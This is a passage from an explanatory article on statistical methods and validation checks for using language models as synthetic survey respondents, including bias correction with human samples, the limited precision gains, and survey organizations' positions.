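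A model can also mislead without leakage. Suppose 50% of religious people and 46% of nonreligious people trust strangers, but a model estimates 52% and 44%. If the groups are equally large, the model's overall average of 48% is correct, but the gap between the groups is 8 points instead of 4. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate led to an estimate about 30% off, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

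To rule out such errors, a researcher would need to know how the model's mistakes vary with every characteristic in her analysis, and Hullman and colleagues note that someone who knew that would no longer need the model.

### Correcting the model with human answers

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many adults in a country think children should learn obedience at home. She has a nationally representative panel of 10,000 people, and she knows each member's age, education and religion. She can afford to interview 500 of them.

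1. The model answers for all 10,000 members, and 62% of its answers are "agree".
2. The researcher picks 500 members at random and interviews them. Of these, 51% agree.
3. For the same 500 people, the model had predicted 60%.
4. The average gap between people and model is 51 − 60 = −9 points.
5. She adds this gap to the model's overall figure and gets 62 − 9 = 53%.

As a formula,

corrected estimate = model's average for everyone + average of (human answer − model's answer) in the human sample

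The result is two points higher than the share of interviewees who agreed because the model predicted 60% agreement among these 500 people and 62% across the whole panel. The random draw may have included a few too many young or secular members, and the correction makes up for that.

It remains valid when the model recalls. Let M be the model's average for the whole panel and H the share of members who would agree if she interviewed them all. In a random sample, the gap between people and model is on average H − M, so the corrected estimate is on average

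M + (H − M) = H

M cancels out, whether it came from simulation, a stereotype or a published table. Suppose the model reproduces a figure of 62% from an old survey by assigning every member a 62% chance of agreeing. The corrected estimate is 62 + (51 − 62) = 51%, which is the human result. The recalled average doesn't distort the estimate, but it adds no information. The model helps only to the extent that it predicts which members are more likely to agree.

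The correction assumes that the interviewees are a random sample of the people for whom the model answered, or that the researcher knows how to reweight them. If only the more educated people agree to an interview, she will correct the model toward their opinions. She must also use the same model version and prompt for both groups.

The model also must not have learned from the 500 interviews. This requirement is weaker than No Training Leakage, since it allows the model to have been trained on the question and every earlier result. But the researcher would violate it by adjusting the prompt until the model also gives 51% for her interviewees. The gap would then disappear, so no correction would be made.

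Finally, the correction applies only to the question and population it came from. She can't use a gap of −9 points on obedience to estimate how far off the model is on religion. She also can't use it to correct a comparison between men and women, because that requires the gap in each group.

### How much precision it adds

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposed combining the two kinds of data in this way, with human subjects as the gold standard. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) extended the idea to randomized experiments, where the researcher corrects the model separately for people who saw a message and people who did not, then subtracts one result from the other.

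Some of their methods use only part of the correction. In the obedience example, the estimate becomes

51 + λ × (62 − 60)

where λ is a number that the researcher estimates from the data. With λ = 1 this is the full correction of 53%, and with λ = 0 it is the human result of 51%. The better the model predicts individual answers, the larger λ should be.

If the panel is very large and λ has its best value, n interviews are worth

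n / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary ones, where ρ is the correlation between the model's answers and those of the people it stands for. With the full correction, and if the model's answers vary as much as people's, they are worth n / (2 − 2ρ). For 500 interviews, that gives:

| Correlation ρ | Full correction | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 357 | 549 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 667 |
| 0.7 | 833 | 980 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the full correction is worse than ignoring the model. It is still right on average, but the model's answers add more noise than information.

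*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026), a software guide, gives a more encouraging example. A researcher has $5,000 to spend on interviews at $5 each and predictions at one cent each. She could interview 1,000 people, but the software recommends 970 interviews and 7,500 simulated people, which lowers the standard error from 0.0595 to 0.0431. Reaching that precision with interviews alone would take about 1,900 of them. But the predictions in this example don't come from a real model. They are the true answers multiplied by 0.5 or 0.6, plus random noise, and they correlate with those answers at about 0.64 and 0.77.

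Real models do much worse. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.35 between predicted and human decisions. In another study that used two large social surveys, the gain was at most 14%. The models that Ahn and colleagues examined explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of individual variation, which would mean gains of about 2% to 12%.

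The estimate also depends on the method. In a demonstration in the same guide, seven methods applied to one artificial dataset gave estimates between 0.15 and 0.50, when the true effect was 0.30. The highest estimate came from the human data alone. A researcher who tried all seven could pick the estimate she liked, so she should choose a method before she sees the results.

### Is it worth the trouble?

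Critics argue that the need for human data cancels the advantage of synthetic respondents. Hullman and colleagues themselves ask whether a researcher with enough interviews to estimate the model's bias would be just as satisfied using the interviews alone. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, warn that validating a model can cost about as much as a traditional survey. Rothschild and colleagues add that online panels are already fairly cheap.

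For an ordinary survey, the savings are small, which supports the critics. With a gain of 13%, a researcher needs 885 interviews to get the precision of 1,000. At $5 per interview, she saves $575. Buying 10,000 predictions at a cent each reduces the saving to $475, less than 10% of the original $5,000 budget, and she still has to learn the method and explain it to readers.

She may not even be able to tell from a pilot study whether the gain will be that large. With 100 interviews, an estimated correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.47, which corresponds to a gain of between 1% and 28%.

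The savings are larger when interviews are expensive. If interviewing a judge or surgeon costs $200, as it might, 115 fewer interviews would save $23,000. But Rothschild and colleagues suspect that models are least accurate for the people who are hardest to reach. That seems plausible, because such groups probably appear less often in the training text.

Defenders of synthetic respondents reply that models are still useful for piloting, where mistakes do less harm. Before a survey goes out, a team can have a model fill in the questionnaire hundreds of times to find questions that nobody can reach or combinations of answers that send people in a loop. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the simulated people resemble real ones.

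Using a model to decide which ideas deserve a human study is riskier. In the replication project by Cui and colleagues, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose a researcher screens 100 candidate messages, ten of which work. At those rates, about eight of the ten would pass, and so would about 75 of the other 90. About 10% of the messages that passed would work, the same share as before the screening.

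Screening could do better than this, because 83% is the highest false-alarm rate that Hullman and colleagues report, and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect real effects. But 81% is also the highest share of main effects that the models reproduced, and they reproduced only 42% in studies on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, so screening could also do worse. GPT-4's success in the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues suggests that ranking messages by predicted effect would work better than counting significant results. A lab that screens ideas with a model should still record how the model's rankings compare with the human results, as Hullman and colleagues recommend.

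### Checks that need little or no human data

Neumann and colleagues propose two inexpensive checks to run before paying for a validation study. One is logical consistency. If simulated men rate a claim's harmfulness at 2 on average and simulated women at 4, the average for everyone must lie between 2 and 4, so a model that gives 5 cannot be describing one population. A stricter version requires the same mix of men and women, such as half and half, to explain the overall average for every claim on a topic.

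They applied the checks to claims that fact-checkers might have to prioritize, on topics such as abortion and immigration. The overall average plausibly lay between the averages for men and women on at least 80% of the claims in only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. A single mix of men and women could explain the averages in 19 combinations.

The other check compares the model's answers with what experts expect, which is that men and women will agree about a harmless statement such as "A circle is round" and disagree more about abortion. None of the nine models passed both parts. GPT-4 showed almost no difference between men and women on either. GPT-4.1 showed a gap of 0.43 points on abortion, as expected, but failed because of a gap of 0.12 on the harmless statements. Failing it for that seems harsh, because even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant with enough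 repetitions. A researcher should therefore decide beforehand how large a gap would matter.

These checks can rule out a model but can't show that it is accurate. A model that had memorized published results for men and women could easily pass the checks and still be wrong about a new question. A model with consistent stereotypes could do the same, since experts may expect the same differences.

### Comparing the model with a simple table

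Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, recommend always comparing a model with a table of the most common answers among people with the same demographics. They tested two Claude and two Llama models on 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. The models at best matched the table on the General Social Survey and were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it on the World Values Survey.

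The models' answers also depended far more on group membership than people's answers do. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. When Chen and colleagues used the simulated answers to choose which group a product team should target, the choice was wrong in 50% to 72% of cases. Using larger models did not solve the problem.

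The table needs human answers to the same question, so a researcher can't use it for a new one. She could compare the model and the table on related questions, but she would still be trusting the model on new questions because it did well on old ones. The comparison is most useful when the model does worse than the table on well-known questions, where recall might have helped it, because such a model is unlikely to do better on new ones.

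### Validation by intended use

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues argue against judging a synthetic sample by a single score. They distinguish predictive validity (the answers match those of the particular people described), distributional validity (the averages and spread match) and substantive validity (relationships, such as differences between age groups, match). Filling in missing answers requires predictive validity, and reporting what share of a country agrees requires distributional validity. Finding out whether older people are more religious than younger ones requires only substantive validity, because the comparison is still correct if the model overestimates everyone's religiosity by ten points.

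In their European survey on attitudes to AI, several models put age and education groups in roughly the right order for general attitudes but got the levels wrong. Attitudes to specific uses of AI at work were harder to reproduce. They call the overall picture "cautiously constructive", while Chen and colleagues are much more negative. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a model can order groups correctly and still misjudge the gap between them. If the real gap between two groups is 4 points and a model's answers show 16, the result is useful only to a researcher who needs the order and not the size of the gap.

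Validation by intended use is a good way to decide what to test, but leakage remains a problem. The European survey took place in 2024, and newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have been trained on its published results. A synthetic sample can be valid for its intended use on one survey because the model recalls the results, yet not be valid for that use on the next survey.

### Stable answers that don't match people

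Researchers shouldn't be reassured when a repeated simulation gives the same result each time. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study that shows why. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr surveyed human participants about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, and had ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini produce 21 synthetic datasets. The study covered 123 variables and 11,648 observations.

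One study tested three ways of producing synthetic respondents. When one prompt generated a whole batch, the results passed an average of 59% of the consistency checks between waves. Generating respondents one after another, each building on the last, raised this to 75%. Creating a varied set of personas and then expanding it into a larger sample raised it to 86%, almost the same as the 87% for people. Yet in nearly all versions, average agreement with the human answers was below 0.50.

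Repetition reduces random error but not systematic error. If the model in the obedience example answered for 100,000 people, its figure of 62% would have a margin of error of 0.3 points but would still be nine points above the corrected estimate of 53%. Recall can also make answers more stable, since a remembered figure doesn't change from week to week.

### Positions of survey organizations

In June 2026, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) to cover synthetic data. Under the code, participants and respondents are human beings, and researchers should not use words such as "poll" and "survey" for data that AI created. Researchers must describe how they generated the simulated answers and what validation they did, and report the number of human responses. If they mix human and simulated answers, they must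 make this clear to readers.

The code does not require companies to say whether the model could have read the questions or the results. A company could therefore comply with it fully and still offer a match with famous surveys as validation. Requiring companies to disclose the model's training cutoff and the publication dates of the test results would make such cases easier to spot.

Rothschild and colleagues, writing as an AAPOR task force, support using synthetic responses for pretesting and exploration but say that replacing people altogether carries profound risks. They prefer the term "synthetic responses" to "synthetic samples" because nobody has drawn a sample. Their opinions are not necessarily those of AAPOR's council. AAPOR has since set up a subcommittee to continue the work.

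NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, takes a similar position in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*. The Pew Research Center, whose own test of digital twins went badly, does not use AI to simulate public opinion, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). Both organizations specialize in surveying people, so they have a stake in whether synthetic respondents are trusted, as do the companies that sell synthetic data. The evidence on individual differences and new questions supports their caution but doesn't justify rejecting every use.

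### A checklist for value surveys

A researcher considering synthetic respondents for a value survey could go through these steps in order and stop when one fails.

1. Write down what the answers are for and which result has to be right: a national average, the order of several countries, a gap between groups or the answers of individuals.
2. Look for existing human data. If a recent survey asked the question, use its results. If it covered only neighboring countries, average those and see whether the model can do better.
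3. Find out what the model may have read. Compare its training cutoff with the publication dates of the questions and results. For the World Values Survey, Hofstede's scores and Schwartz's questionnaires, assume that it has read both, even if it fails to recite them.
4. Choose the model version, prompt and answer format on other questions, and don't change them afterwards. Name the ends of every answer scale in words.
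5. Run the inexpensive checks. See whether the average for everyone lies between the averages for the groups, and whether groups differ where experts expect it. Drop the model if it fails by a margin that matters.
6. For piloting, stop here and treat any pattern in the answers as an idea to test on people. For anything else, continue.
7. Put the actual questions to a random sample of the target population. Include enough people from every country or group that the report will compare. For each of them, have the model answer from the same profile, without access to the person's answers.
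8. Compare the model with simple alternatives on this sample, such as the last published figure and a table of answers by age, education and country.
9. Calculate the correlation between the model's answers and people's, and from it how many interviews the model would save. If the saving is small, report the human results alone.
10. Otherwise, apply the correction method chosen in advance, separately for each question and group. Give the human-only estimate next to the corrected one.
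11. State how many people answered and how many answers came from a model. Name the model and its training cutoff, publish the prompt, and don't call the simulated part a survey.
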